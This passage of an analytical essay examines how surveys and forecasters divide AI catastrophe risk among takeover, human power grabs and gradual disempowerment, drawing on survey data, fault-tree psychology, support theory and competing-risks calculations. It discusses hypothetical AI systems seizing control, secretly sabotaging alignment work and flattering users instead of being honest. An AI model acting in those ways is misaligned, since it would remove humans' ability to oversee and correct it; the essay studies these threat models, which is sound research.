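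Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar averages. Each scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, while 77 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

The scenario about easily measured goals, which comes from the "going out with a whimper" half of Christiano's 2019 post, is the closest to an uncontrolled outcome. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told respondents to leave out any case in which the superintelligence or influence-seeking scenario also occurred. If a respondent thought that 30 per cent of AI catastrophes would begin with institutions chasing bad measures, and that two thirds of those would end with AI systems seizing control, the right answer for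 this scenario would be 10 per cent, and the other 20 points would count as takeover. A respondent who agreed with Christiano that a robot takeover would follow the slow phase within about a year should have given this scenario close to nothing.

The exclusion is reasonable, because without it people would count the same future twice. But it means the median for this scenario measures only how likely respondents thought it was that a slow loss would finish without a takeover. They may have thought a slow loss was much more likely to begin than to finish that way.

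Some respondents described their "other" scenarios in comments. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett reported that most of these had no public write-up and that the rest had been explored in less detail than the five on the list. They published only a shortened version of the results, without the comments. In August 2020 Critch had not yet published the production web story, and the paper on gradual disempowerment came out more than four years later. A researcher who already had something similar in mind would have had to stretch the scenario about easily measured goals to cover it or put it under "other".

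The 20 per cent is also conditional on a catastrophe. For a respondent who thought AI had a 10 per cent chance of causing one, it would come to 2 per cent overall.

### Larger leftovers and missing ones

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six and broke it down by cause. He gave unaligned AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He also included two residual categories for human-made risks, "unforeseen" at 1 in 30 and "other" at 1 in 50. Together they come to 5.3 per cent, about a third of his total and more than any named risk except AI.

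Ord had a good reason to make the unforeseen category large. Scientists who tried in 1930 to list the dangers of the following century would have missed nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI. Even fission was not discovered until 1938. Ord did not give the category a higher probability, because he expected humanity to take such risks more seriously by the time new ones appeared. Five years earlier, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had given "unknown consequences" only 0.1 per cent over a hundred years, about a thirtieth of Ord's figure for unforeseen dangers. They gave no number for global system collapse or bad global governance, the two items on their list that most resemble a world with no one in control.

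Ord's "other" category consists of dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord also mentioned "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over more and more power, but his table has just one line for AI, at 1 in 10. He may have counted the slow slide in that line, as a dystopia under "other", or not at all. One reader listed five kinds of AI catastrophe that the 1 in 10 might cover and could not tell which Ord had meant.

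A review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a leftover that is bigger than the named risk. The reviewer gives a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about 8 per cent to extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI "in other ways". The figures come straight after a sentence in which the reviewer agrees with the philosopher Will MacAskill, so a reader could easily take them for MacAskill's. They are the reviewer's own. The smaller figure is the product of five steps:

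0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

In order, these are the chances that someone builds superintelligent AI, that ordinary training fails to align it, that further research fails too, that near misses do not lead people to shut it down, and that it is able to kill everyone. The review calls the near-miss step roughly a coin flip, and a 40 per cent chance that near misses fail to prompt a shutdown reproduces the total. The 8 per cent is three times that total and is given without a calculation. It is also the chance that AI "will be used to cause" these outcomes. Taken literally, that wording would exclude an unintended loss of control.

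Survey questions can obscure uncontrolled outcomes even without an "other" category. The 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, put extinction and severe disempowerment in the same question. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three things that this wording combines: whether people survive, whether civilisation still works, and whether humans have meaningful agency. In an uncontrolled outcome, people might lose only their agency.

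*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the full account of the 2023 survey, includes a narrower version of the question. A separate random group of 661 researchers estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same result. Any catastrophe caused this way is also caused by AI advances, so their answers should have been no higher than those to the general question. Instead the median was 10 per cent, against 5 for the general question, and the mean was 19.4 per cent, against 16.2. The medians were the same in 2022. With groups this large, chance would rarely produce such a gap in the 2023 means. More likely, the narrower question reminded people of a way for things to go wrong.

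*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which small changes in how researchers asked the question shifted college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen example odds for other unlikely events.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question to 241 language models, the kind of AI that runs chatbots. Each model also had to choose the most likely primary cause from malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI, with no "other" option. Competitive drift would go under the AI race, whose description includes companies that automate human labour until people depend on AI. But the same option covers militaries whose autonomous weapons start an accidental war. Rogue AI received 88 per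 cent of the answers and the AI race 10 per cent.

Each answer named only the leading cause, so the 10 per cent of answers that named the race do not measure its share of the risk. If every model had put rogue AI at 60 per cent and the race at 40, every answer would have named rogue AI. Multiplying the race's 10 per cent of answers by the models' median risk of 10 per cent therefore does not show that competition poses a 1 per cent risk. Kauk also warns that the models' estimates probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts. The people who wrote that material seldom gave uncontrolled outcomes a probability, so the models had few such estimates to draw on.

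### The car that would not start

Psychologists studied leftover categories long before anyone used them for AI. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree (a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail) for a car that would not start. The full tree had six main branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty ignition system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for.

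Two more groups saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. Anyone who fully allowed for the missing causes would have moved those causes' share to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table gives the mean answers in per cent. The last column shows what "all other problems" should have received, based on the answers of the people who saw the full tree.

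| Group | Battery | Starting system | Fuel | Ignition | Other engine faults | Mischief | All other | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full tree | 26.4 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.4 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 7.8 | |
| 29 students, three branches missing | 43.2 | – | 30.9 | – | 11.6 | – | 14.0 | 46.8 |
| 26 students, the other three missing | – | 35.7 | – | 34.3 | – | 7.3 | 22.7 | 61.1 |
| 13 mechanics, full tree | 41.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 24.8 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | |
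| 16 mechanics, three branches missing | 48.3 | – | 22.9 | – | 7.3 | – | 21.5 | 44.1 |

People who saw the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief gave them 39 points in total. Among students who did not see those branches, "all other problems" rose by only about 6 points, from 7.8 to 14.0, and the rest went to the battery, fuel and engine branches still on the page. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. An incomplete list can therefore lower the total as well as divide it up wrongly.

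The mechanics moved about 15 of the missing 38 points to "all other problems", or 41 per cent, while the students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16 per cent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh given that difference. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern for what it calls pruning bias. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust completely. Expertise therefore helps, but nobody has experience with AI catastrophes.

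The experiment has a limitation that matters for AI. Slovic and colleagues compared one group's answers with another's, not with records of why cars fail. The results show that people's answers depend on the list they are given, but not which list led to more accurate answers.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), they may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under a branch they can see (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). All three could affect estimates about AI. A respondent might never have heard of the production web, might file it under AI takeover because it involves powerful machines, or might assume that experts would have listed it if it mattered.

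Lack of imagination probably affects slow outcomes more than sudden ones, because a robot army is easier to picture than thirty years of falling wages and ignored elections. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. People overestimated dramatic causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimated undramatic ones that kill one person at a time, such as diabetes. Experts, too, are slow to detect damage that accumulates. They had long counted mining accidents among the harms of burning coal before they discovered what acid rain did to ecosystems.

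A name can also push an estimate too high. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. When geneticists raised some remote dangers of recombinant DNA in the 1970s, public discussion made those dangers so vivid that some people came to assume laboratories were full of monsters. Gradual disempowerment has had a name, a paper and television coverage since 2025, and an estimate made now might be higher partly for that reason.

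### What unpacking does to a probability

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. Tversky and Koehler instead attach a judged probability to the description. Let s(A) be the support for description A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging, and let B be the alternative. The judged probability of A rather than B is

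P(A,B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory's main assumption is that people usually give a general description less support than they give its parts when those are spelled out. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but people tend to give the longer version a higher probability. Psychologists call spelling out the parts "unpacking". When people judge how likely A is compared with an alternative B, unpacking A raises the judged probability of A, and unpacking B lowers it.

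Suppose someone divides the possible AI catastrophes into AI takeover, human power grab and "other", with supports of 4, 3 and 3. These numbers are invented. The alternative to "other" then has a support of 4 + 3 = 7, so the judged probability of "other", given a catastrophe, is

3 / (3 + 7) = 30%.

Now the same person sees "other" split into gradual disempowerment, an accidental war, and anything else. (Assume that the person sorts every future into only one of these.) With the parts in view, their supports are 2, 2 and 1, which makes 5 in place of 3. The probability becomes

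5 / (5 + 7) = 5/12, or about 42%.

The person has learned nothing new, but their probability of takeover has fallen from 40 per cent to 33, and their probability of the power grab from 30 to 25. They now give gradual disempowerment alone 2/12, or about 17 per cent, where before they gave it no separate probability.

The formula does not show whether 30 or 42 per cent is the better estimate. An estimator who dislikes the first answer could get almost any other by choosing where to add detail, for example by unpacking "other" and leaving takeover in one piece. Suppose the estimator also splits takeover into three parts and the power grab into two, each part with a support of 2. "Other" then gets 5 out of 15, or 33 per cent, much closer to the original 30. A fair comparison needs about the same amount of detail for every outcome, but most published lists describe several versions of AI takeover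 and cover everything else in a phrase.

Tversky and Koehler found that the total of people's separate judgements is more inflated when they give probabilities than when they give frequencies. The car experiment asked for frequencies (so many trips out of every 100), while estimates about AI are nearly always probabilities, so the effect should be larger for AI if the theory carries over. The AI researchers' answers about "human inability to control" AI suggest that it does, at least in part. Their answers went further than unpacking requires, because they gave one kind of catastrophe a higher probability than the general category that contains it.

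Support theory does not fit every result. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them add up to 100 per cent. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues cite earlier work that found lower totals, report experiments that found totals both above and below 100 per cent, and extend the theory to account for them. These results are a reason not to apply a fixed correction, such as doubling the probability someone gives to "other".

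### Whether the 2020 survey fits

The survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett seems at first to contradict the idea that people neglect what a list leaves out, because "other scenarios" came first when such neglect should have put it last.

Support theory, however, implies only that "other" would have received more if its contents had been on the list. It does not predict how "other" will rank. Among the students whose tree left out the battery, fuel and engine branches, "all other problems" got three times as much probability as mischief, but still far less than the 61.1 per cent that the full tree implied. Similarly, 20 per cent could be the largest median in the survey and still be too small.

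Unlike students looking at a diagram of a car, the respondents also worked on AI risk, and some described their own scenarios in the comments. A researcher who has spent months on an unpublished scenario has already unpacked "other" in private, so the theory suggests that person would give it a higher number. The mechanics, who presumably knew several causes missing from their tree, moved more to "other" than the students did.

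The averages may be similar partly because people who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see. An even split over six options would give each 16.7 per cent, and the means for the five named scenarios were between 15 and 18 per cent. Respondents' median confidence was 2 out of 6, so it seems likely that some of them did this. But 64 per cent gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios, which they would not have done if they had divided their points evenly. The averages are similar mainly because respondents favoured different scenarios.

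All the respondents chose from the same six options, so the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. A new survey could, by randomly giving half the respondents the original list and the other half a list that also named gradual disempowerment and a few other slow outcomes. If the added options and the remaining "other" together got about as much probability as the old "other", the 20 per cent was a considered judgement. If they got much more, the respondents in 2020 had probably given too little probability to outcomes that nobody had yet described to them.

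## Where one kind of catastrophe ends and another begins

Naming gradual disempowerment in a survey would help only if respondents agreed on which futures it covers. People can add up the probabilities of different outcomes only when every future falls into exactly one category, and the usual categories for AI catastrophe overlap. For example, the founder of a shipping company in 2050 might still own most of the shares, while AI systems plan the routes, negotiate the contracts, lobby the government and write the reports, which the founder signs without understanding them. If most large companies and ministries worked like this, one estimator might say that a few owners held power, another that AI systems held it, and another that nobody did.

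### Whether takeover and power concentration leave anything over

Tom Davidson, who has also written about how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, thinks few plausible futures belong in a separate category. In rough notes on the gradual disempowerment paper, he argued that the paper's most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding most of the power.

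Suppose AI is well aligned. People stop earning wages, but the income goes to whoever owns the companies, land and computers. These owners would not need to understand the new economy to keep their share, because capable AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, they would probably save little, because anyone could build more computers and run more AI workers, and this competition would push the wage down towards the cost of running one. If AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

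Davidson expects people who keep their money to keep their influence over culture. AI may produce nearly everything they read and watch, but they would still choose what to pay for. People who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

Davidson accepts that a government which no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to look after them, but doubts that the people running the government would lose power too. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so only dozens of people would have to coordinate. Each could have an honest, superintelligent adviser warning of what was coming. They would also deal with the same rivals repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson could not think of a concrete choice that would force Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the head of an AI company to give up power for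 good. At worst, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then control the delegates' resources afterwards. In this future a small elite keeps its influence while most people lose theirs, so it counts as power concentration even if nobody in the elite tried to seize power.

If AI is badly misaligned and seeks power, the result is an ordinary takeover. That leaves AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power, and Davidson doubts that they would stay that way. While people were slowly losing influence, companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans. Systems that were aligned well enough to make progress would help align their successors even better. Any that secretly sabotaged the work would be seeking power after all. Davidson thinks people would probably notice if systems failed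 to help but didn't hide it.

Davidson concluded that all humans could conceivably lose power even if alignment were solved, but guessed that this was a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If each of those had a 10 per cent chance, this outcome would have a 1 per cent chance. He gave no calculation for the ratio.

The ratio also applies only to futures in which people have solved alignment. Suppose that mildly misaligned systems from hundreds of companies crowd people out, though none of them seeks power. That outcome is uncontrolled, because no person or AI planned it and no single party steers what follows, but it falls under misalignment in Davidson's comparison. He called this version distinct and worth some consideration, but gave it no number. Someone who accepts the ten-to-one ratio therefore still has no probability for uncontrolled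 outcomes.

### Davidson's best case for the other side

Davidson then built the strongest version he could of the argument he was criticising. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies spread across rival blocs such as the United States, China and Europe, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting the leading companies' systems for customers. The most competitive systems spend some of their effort on worthless aims of their own. People who use them get ahead of people who do not, and adopt beliefs that justify using them, such as that an AI's projects are as good as anyone's, or that nobody should care what happens in 20 years.

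Such people do not want an AI system that tells them they are wrong, so companies gradually stop selling one. A shrinking minority objects and keeps some control by investing, but its members start fewer AI companies because they disapprove of the business. Those who do start one tend to change their beliefs to suit it. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that takes more than 99 per cent of the value for its own purposes and leaves its owner the rest.

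The leaders fail to stop this partly because there are hundreds of them and none expects to die from it. They also cannot trust one another's AIs. One country's AI could confirm that another's would keep a promise only after inspecting all of that system's code and training data. The other country refuses because the inspecting AI is also unverified and might pass on what it learns.

Davidson also tried to tell a story in which people have solved alignment. In it, companies know how to make honest AI, but customers and governments prefer to be flattered, and the companies come to believe their own reassurances. A few people who still want the truth get honest advisers and keep their share of the world's wealth, which is below 1 per cent, but they lose the vote on what to do with the rest.

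He found both stories more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die off, which he did not expect to happen in these futures. AI would also have to be truthful wherever people could check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to answers they could not check. Both stories also avoid a step that Davidson thought hard to defend. If a few people gain power first, they have strong reason to keep it, so for everyone to lose control, power probably has to stay widely spread until AI has it. That condition is demanding, since many writers expect AI to concentrate power early.

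### What the paper's authors replied

Kulveit answered that the argument depends on what "aligned" means. In the ordinary sense, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Kulveit thinks people could gradually lose influence even if all AI were aligned in this sense, and that power need not end up with a few humans. He agrees with Davidson about AI aligned in a much stronger sense, which would carry out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. But they disagree about more than the definition, because Davidson replied that even with AI aligned only in the ordinary sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

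Another of the paper's authors called dependence on misalignment a very weak condition, since today's AI systems are already misaligned. This author worried more that a company may know how to align its AI and still not do it, because the safer version performs worse and a rival will not wait. An estimator would classify the resulting catastrophe as misalignment if they focused on what was wrong with the AI, or as competitive drift if they focused on why it was deployed.

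Kulveit also doubted that people who formally own wealth or hold office will keep control. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and how to spend it, but now has almost none. In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud made a similar point about the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new source of wealth.

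One reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers partly because they remembered these examples. The reader thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest. The history does show that a title can outlast its power. But royal power passed to parliaments and ministers, so the history is poor evidence that power can pass to nobody.

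Kulveit raised a similar objection to Davidson's claim that customers control culture, pointing out that culture also shapes what customers want. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich. Davidson found the comparison interesting but noted that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, whereas nobody owns the people behind those accounts. One of the paper's authors replied that many of the owners would be shareholders in companies competing to produce the most effective clickbait. If so, nobody would have chosen the resulting change in public taste, even though every system that shaped it had an owner.

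Honest advisers like Davidson's might still be outmatched. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, imagines that everyone has an AI that faithfully represents them. Companies and states, which have their own goals, would also have AI, probably much more of it. Today, a person who sues a large company faces the best human lawyer it can hire, and might still outwit that lawyer. In Kulveit's scenario, the person's cheap model would face a corporate one with far more computing power. The company's systems would also share information and act together, while millions of personal ones would each pursue something different. Kulveit thinks personal AI would help somewhat, but that people would also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

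Catastrophes are even harder to classify when an AI serves a government as an institution rather than the president personally. Kulveit expects officials in such a government to eventually approve whatever the AI proposes. Davidson asked why they would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's formal duty to protect its people. If Kulveit is right, the state goes on taxing, building and negotiating after every human in it has lost real influence. An estimator then has to decide whether "the state" counts as a party in control, which is partly a question of definition, before giving a probability.

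Duvenaud is less sure than Kulveit that good advisers would fail. He thinks it depends on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race. They might also compete to make threats they could not withdraw, or refuse a complicated deal because it might weaken their states later.

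Duvenaud's analogy for the harder case is a troop of monkeys in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some monkeys have human representatives who sincerely take their side, and a few own shares. But the representatives create less wealth than people who work only for themselves, so they slowly lose influence. Companies and the government keep offering huge sums for the land or demanding them in tax, until even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. Duvenaud welcomes corrections to the analogy. It omits a difference that matters to Davidson's argument, which is that humans would hold every important office when the process began, whereas no monkey founded the city or runs its government.

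One of the paper's authors argued that people who hold office might still give up control, because a ruler could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over the domain afterwards. Each ruler who took such a deal would put pressure on the others, since a careful ruler might not last long enough to protect the future. Even rulers who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to split the gains, and no split is obviously correct. Davidson answered that an aligned AI would keep representing the ruler's interests after the handover, so the deal harms the ruler only if the AI is misaligned.

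The replies are strongest against the inference from owning something to controlling it. They are weaker at explaining why a few dozen well-informed and very powerful people would all fail to protect themselves, and Davidson's remainder is small because he doubts that they would.

### One hundred futures, sorted in different ways

The effect of the labels is easiest to see when everyone agrees about what will happen. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. In 10, AI systems seize control. In 8, a small group of humans stages a coup. In 12, many separate AI systems gain most of the wealth and most public offices, lawfully and without a plan. In another 10, the owners of AI companies end up dominant although they never sought to rule. The remaining 60 go well.

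| What happens | Futures | Who is in control at the end, counting all AI systems as one party | Who is in control at the end, counting uncoordinated AI systems as no one | Did anyone plan it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize control | 10 | AI | AI | Yes |
| A small group of humans stages a coup | 8 | Humans | Humans | Yes |
| Many AI systems lawfully gain most wealth and offices | 12 | AI | No one | No |
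| Owners become dominant without seeking it | 10 | Humans | Humans | No |
| Things go well | 60 | – | – | – |
| **Futures without a controller or a plan** | | **0** | **12** | **22** |

Estimators who expect exactly the same futures can report different probabilities because they sort those futures differently. One who counts all AI systems as a single party gives AI control 22 per cent, control by a few humans 18 per cent and "no one" zero. Another, who treats AI systems that do not coordinate as "no one", gives that category 12 per cent. A third, who sorts by whether anybody planned the result, puts 22 per cent in the unplanned category.

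Adding their figures together gives too high a total. A reader who added 22 per cent for AI control, 18 per cent for control by a few humans and 22 per cent for unplanned catastrophes would get 62 per cent, although only 40 per cent of the futures go badly. That reader would have counted both the lawful rise of AI systems and the accidental rise of the owners twice.

An uncontrolled outcome has to be unplanned and have no single party steering events, which gives 12 per cent here. That figure depends on what counts as a single party. If the AI systems in those 12 futures bargained with one another and acted as a bloc, they would be a single party, and the figure would fall to zero. If the dominant owners were 500 rivals who could not agree on anything, no single party would be steering those futures either, and the figure would rise to 22. People who study power concentration disagree about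 how small a group has to be for its power to count as concentrated. Some worry mostly about one ruler or a handful, and others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power.

### Where published classifications put the borderline cases

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* classifies catastrophes mainly by who ends up with power. It covers a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. It describes three routes that can reinforce one another: power grabs, economic forces, and interference with most people's ability to understand events and act together. In part of the economic route, a government that relies on revenue from AI companies stops depending on its citizens, a process that is also central to gradual disempowerment.

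In its notes, 80,000 Hours says that gradual disempowerment and power concentration overlap heavily but differ in who ends up in control. Gradual disempowerment can leave AI systems with the power and, in the extreme, humans with none, whereas power concentration always leaves some humans in charge and also includes sudden seizures. 80,000 Hours also describes gradual disempowerment as a way for AI systems to gain power without seeking it, and says there is no clear line between human and AI power concentration. In the example of 100 futures, this scheme would put the 12 under AI and the 10 under a small group of humans, again leaving none under "no one".

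Rose Hadshar, who wrote the article, described a form of power concentration in an interview with 80,000 Hours that looks a lot like gradual disempowerment from the outside. In her scenario, elections continue, and the candidate who promises voters the best material benefits wins. People go along with it because they are getting rich, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else reads and believes.

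The article's fictional scenario is similar. By 2035, executives at two AI companies control most of the advice that reaches the American government. They could seize power openly but do not need to, because their AI systems steer every major decision towards what the executives want. If the executives had also come to rely on those systems to tell them what to want, a careful estimator would have to move the scenario to a different category, even though voters would see the same elections and prosperity.

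Another researcher's notes distinguish power concentration from a "power shift", in which many actors still hold power but none of them is human. The distinction is useful because it puts the 12 futures in their own category. But the researcher had no firm view on how to divide the probability between the two outcomes.

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws the line earlier, at how people lose power. He lists three routes to human disempowerment: a group of humans might use AI to seize power, AI systems might seize it themselves, or people might use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand or shape. He counts only the second as a takeover, and that is the one he analyses.

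Bales also distinguishes the kinds of power that people could lose. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. Under incapacitation, people can no longer build good lives for themselves. Under disenfranchisement, AI systems determine the course of civilisation and humanity loses its influence over it. These can occur separately. If AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy and left people in charge of the Earth, people could live well and still have no say in most of what happened. Even if a human dictatorship took all influence away from billions of people, it would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because a human would still be making the decisions.

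His classification allows for an uncontrolled outcome, but his analysis mostly leaves it out. He argues that AI systems with modest, short-term goals have little reason to seize civilisation, but adds in the notes that many such systems might together disenfranchise humanity without aiming to. He sets this possibility aside because, he writes, working out how large numbers of AI systems would interact would need a paper of its own. That limit is reasonable for one paper on takeover, but an estimate of total risk based on its list of the assumptions behind takeover would leave out cases in which nobody takes over.

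Sorting by intention is also difficult, as Duvenaud pointed out when asked about human power grabs. A coup that takes one night is easy to tell from ordinary business, but the more slowly things change, the less grabbing power differs from growing so that competitors don't overtake you. Duvenaud asked whether starting a company or a political party is a power grab. Founders usually want influence, but most would deny wanting to rule. If a founder becomes dominant after 30 years of acquisitions that each made commercial sense, an estimator could defend either label.

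He also described a government that gives a slightly superhuman AI muddled instructions. Some officials want it to care about world peace, and others want it to put their own country first. Factions keep editing the instructions, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else permanently loses their influence. Many people planned parts of this outcome, but nobody planned all of it, and the AI brings it about by following its instructions.

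### When one catastrophe prevents another

Some overlaps disappear if estimators agree to count only the catastrophe that comes first. Statisticians call this kind of method competing risks analysis. A patient who dies of a heart attack this year cannot die of cancer in ten years, so the chance of dying of cancer depends partly on how dangerous heart disease is. Similarly, an AI takeover in 2032 would prevent a slow loss of control that might otherwise have happened by 2050.

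The basic formula is

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_k(u) S(u) du.

Here k is the kind of catastrophe, t is the deadline, and u is any moment from the start to the deadline. The rate h_k(u) measures how likely k is to strike at u if no catastrophe has struck before, and S(u) is the probability that none has. Their product is the chance that k strikes at u and is the first to do so. The integral adds this up over all the moments until t to give F_k(t), the probability that k happens by the deadline and happens first. Every kind of catastrophe reduces S(u), so each one affects the probabilities of the others.

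Take some invented rates. For ten years, the risk of an AI takeover is 3 per cent a year and the risk of a human power grab is 2 per cent. Both risks then end, perhaps because people have learned to control AI and to guard against coups. For the next 30 years the only risk is competitive drift, at 4 per cent a year. (These are continuous rates, which is why the formulas below use exponentials.)

If nothing could happen before it, drift would have a probability of

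1 − e^(−0.04 × 30) = 1 − e^(−1.2) ≈ 70%.

But the world has to get through the first ten years, and the probability of that is e^(−0.05 × 10), or about 61 per cent. The overall probability of drift is therefore

0.61 × 0.70 ≈ 42%.

If the deadline is year 20, drift has had only ten years to happen, so its probability is 0.61 × (1 − e^(−0.4)), or about 20 per cent. The probability is zero if the deadline is year 10.

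| Deadline | Takeover first | Power grab first | Drift first | None so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 23.6% | 15.7% | 0% | 60.7% |
| Year 20 | 23.6% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 40.7% |
| Year 40 | 23.6% | 15.7% | 42.4% | 18.3% |

At these rates, a forecaster would be right to leave drift out of a ten-year forecast but would have to call it the most likely catastrophe over forty years. Many published questions have near deadlines. The experts in the Delphi study and the Metaculus forecasters looked ahead only to 2030. The 70 per cent figure, by contrast, fits a claim that gradual disempowerment will happen if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first.

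The example also shows why progress against one danger can raise the probability of another. Suppose that safety research halves the takeover rate to 1.5 per cent a year. The probability of a takeover falls from 23.6 to 12.7 per cent, but the probability of drift rises from 42.4 to 49.2 per cent, because more futures last long enough for it to happen. The total risk of catastrophe over 40 years falls by only about 3 points, from 81.7 to 78.8 per cent. A forecaster could therefore raise an estimate of drift after good news about alignment without being inconsistent.

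Critch's figures have the same structure. His 50 per cent for industrial dehumanization is an overall probability, like the 42 per cent in the example. It implies 77 per cent for futures without the earlier kind of extinction, which corresponds to the example's 70. The match is approximate because Critch's two risks overlap somewhat in time. If the chance of losing control of early AGI fell to zero and nothing else changed, the risk of dehumanization would probably be a little below 77 per cent, since some of the futures spared the earlier extinction would have less time left for it.

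Critch's dates show how much the deadline matters. Asked only about points of no return before 2030, he would have given 28 points to an early loss of control and at most 10 to dehumanization. With a deadline of 2040, he would have given at least 40 points to dehumanization and at most 35 to an early loss of control.

The method assumes that the first catastrophe rules out the others, which may not be true of a power grab. 80,000 Hours notes that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one country might still be far from ruling the world. That country would still be competing with others, and drift could follow. If half of the power grabs in the example left countries competing and drift continued at the same rate, drift would happen in a further 5 or 6 per cent of futures. An estimator would have to decide whether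 to count those futures as power grabs, as drift or as a separate category.

The risks may also increase each other. One researcher who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper said that a good part of his interest in the subject comes from believing that it makes a takeover more likely. People who have handed over their companies, armies and news have less to resist with. If the takeover risk continues at 4 per cent a year alongside drift after year 10, instead of ending then, the probability that drift comes first drops from 42 to 28 per cent, even though drift itself is as strong as before.

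Putting catastrophes in order also requires a date for each. A coup has a date, but drift would have to be dated from its point of no return, which people might recognise only years later, if at all. Suppose humanity passes that point in year 25, AI systems seize what is left in year 26, and historians agree in year 30 that people had already lost control before the seizure. Drift came first if it is dated from the point of no return, but the takeover came first if drift is dated from when anyone could have known about it.

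Under the 2020 survey's rule, any slow loss of control that ends in an AI takeover counts as a takeover, regardless of which came first.

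## Saying when control has been lost

Anyone who has decided which futures count as uncontrolled still needs a test for whether one has happened. The lack of a good test has already limited the questions that forecasters answer. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, wanted to ask about existential catastrophe from AI in a broad sense, but it ended up asking about extinction and something close to it.

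### What the 2023 study counted

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI read, argued and revised their forecasts. Eleven were "concerned" specialists, most of them researchers on AI safety or related subjects. The other 11, the "skeptics", were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, though much of the work went into finding events before 2030 that would change the participants' minds.

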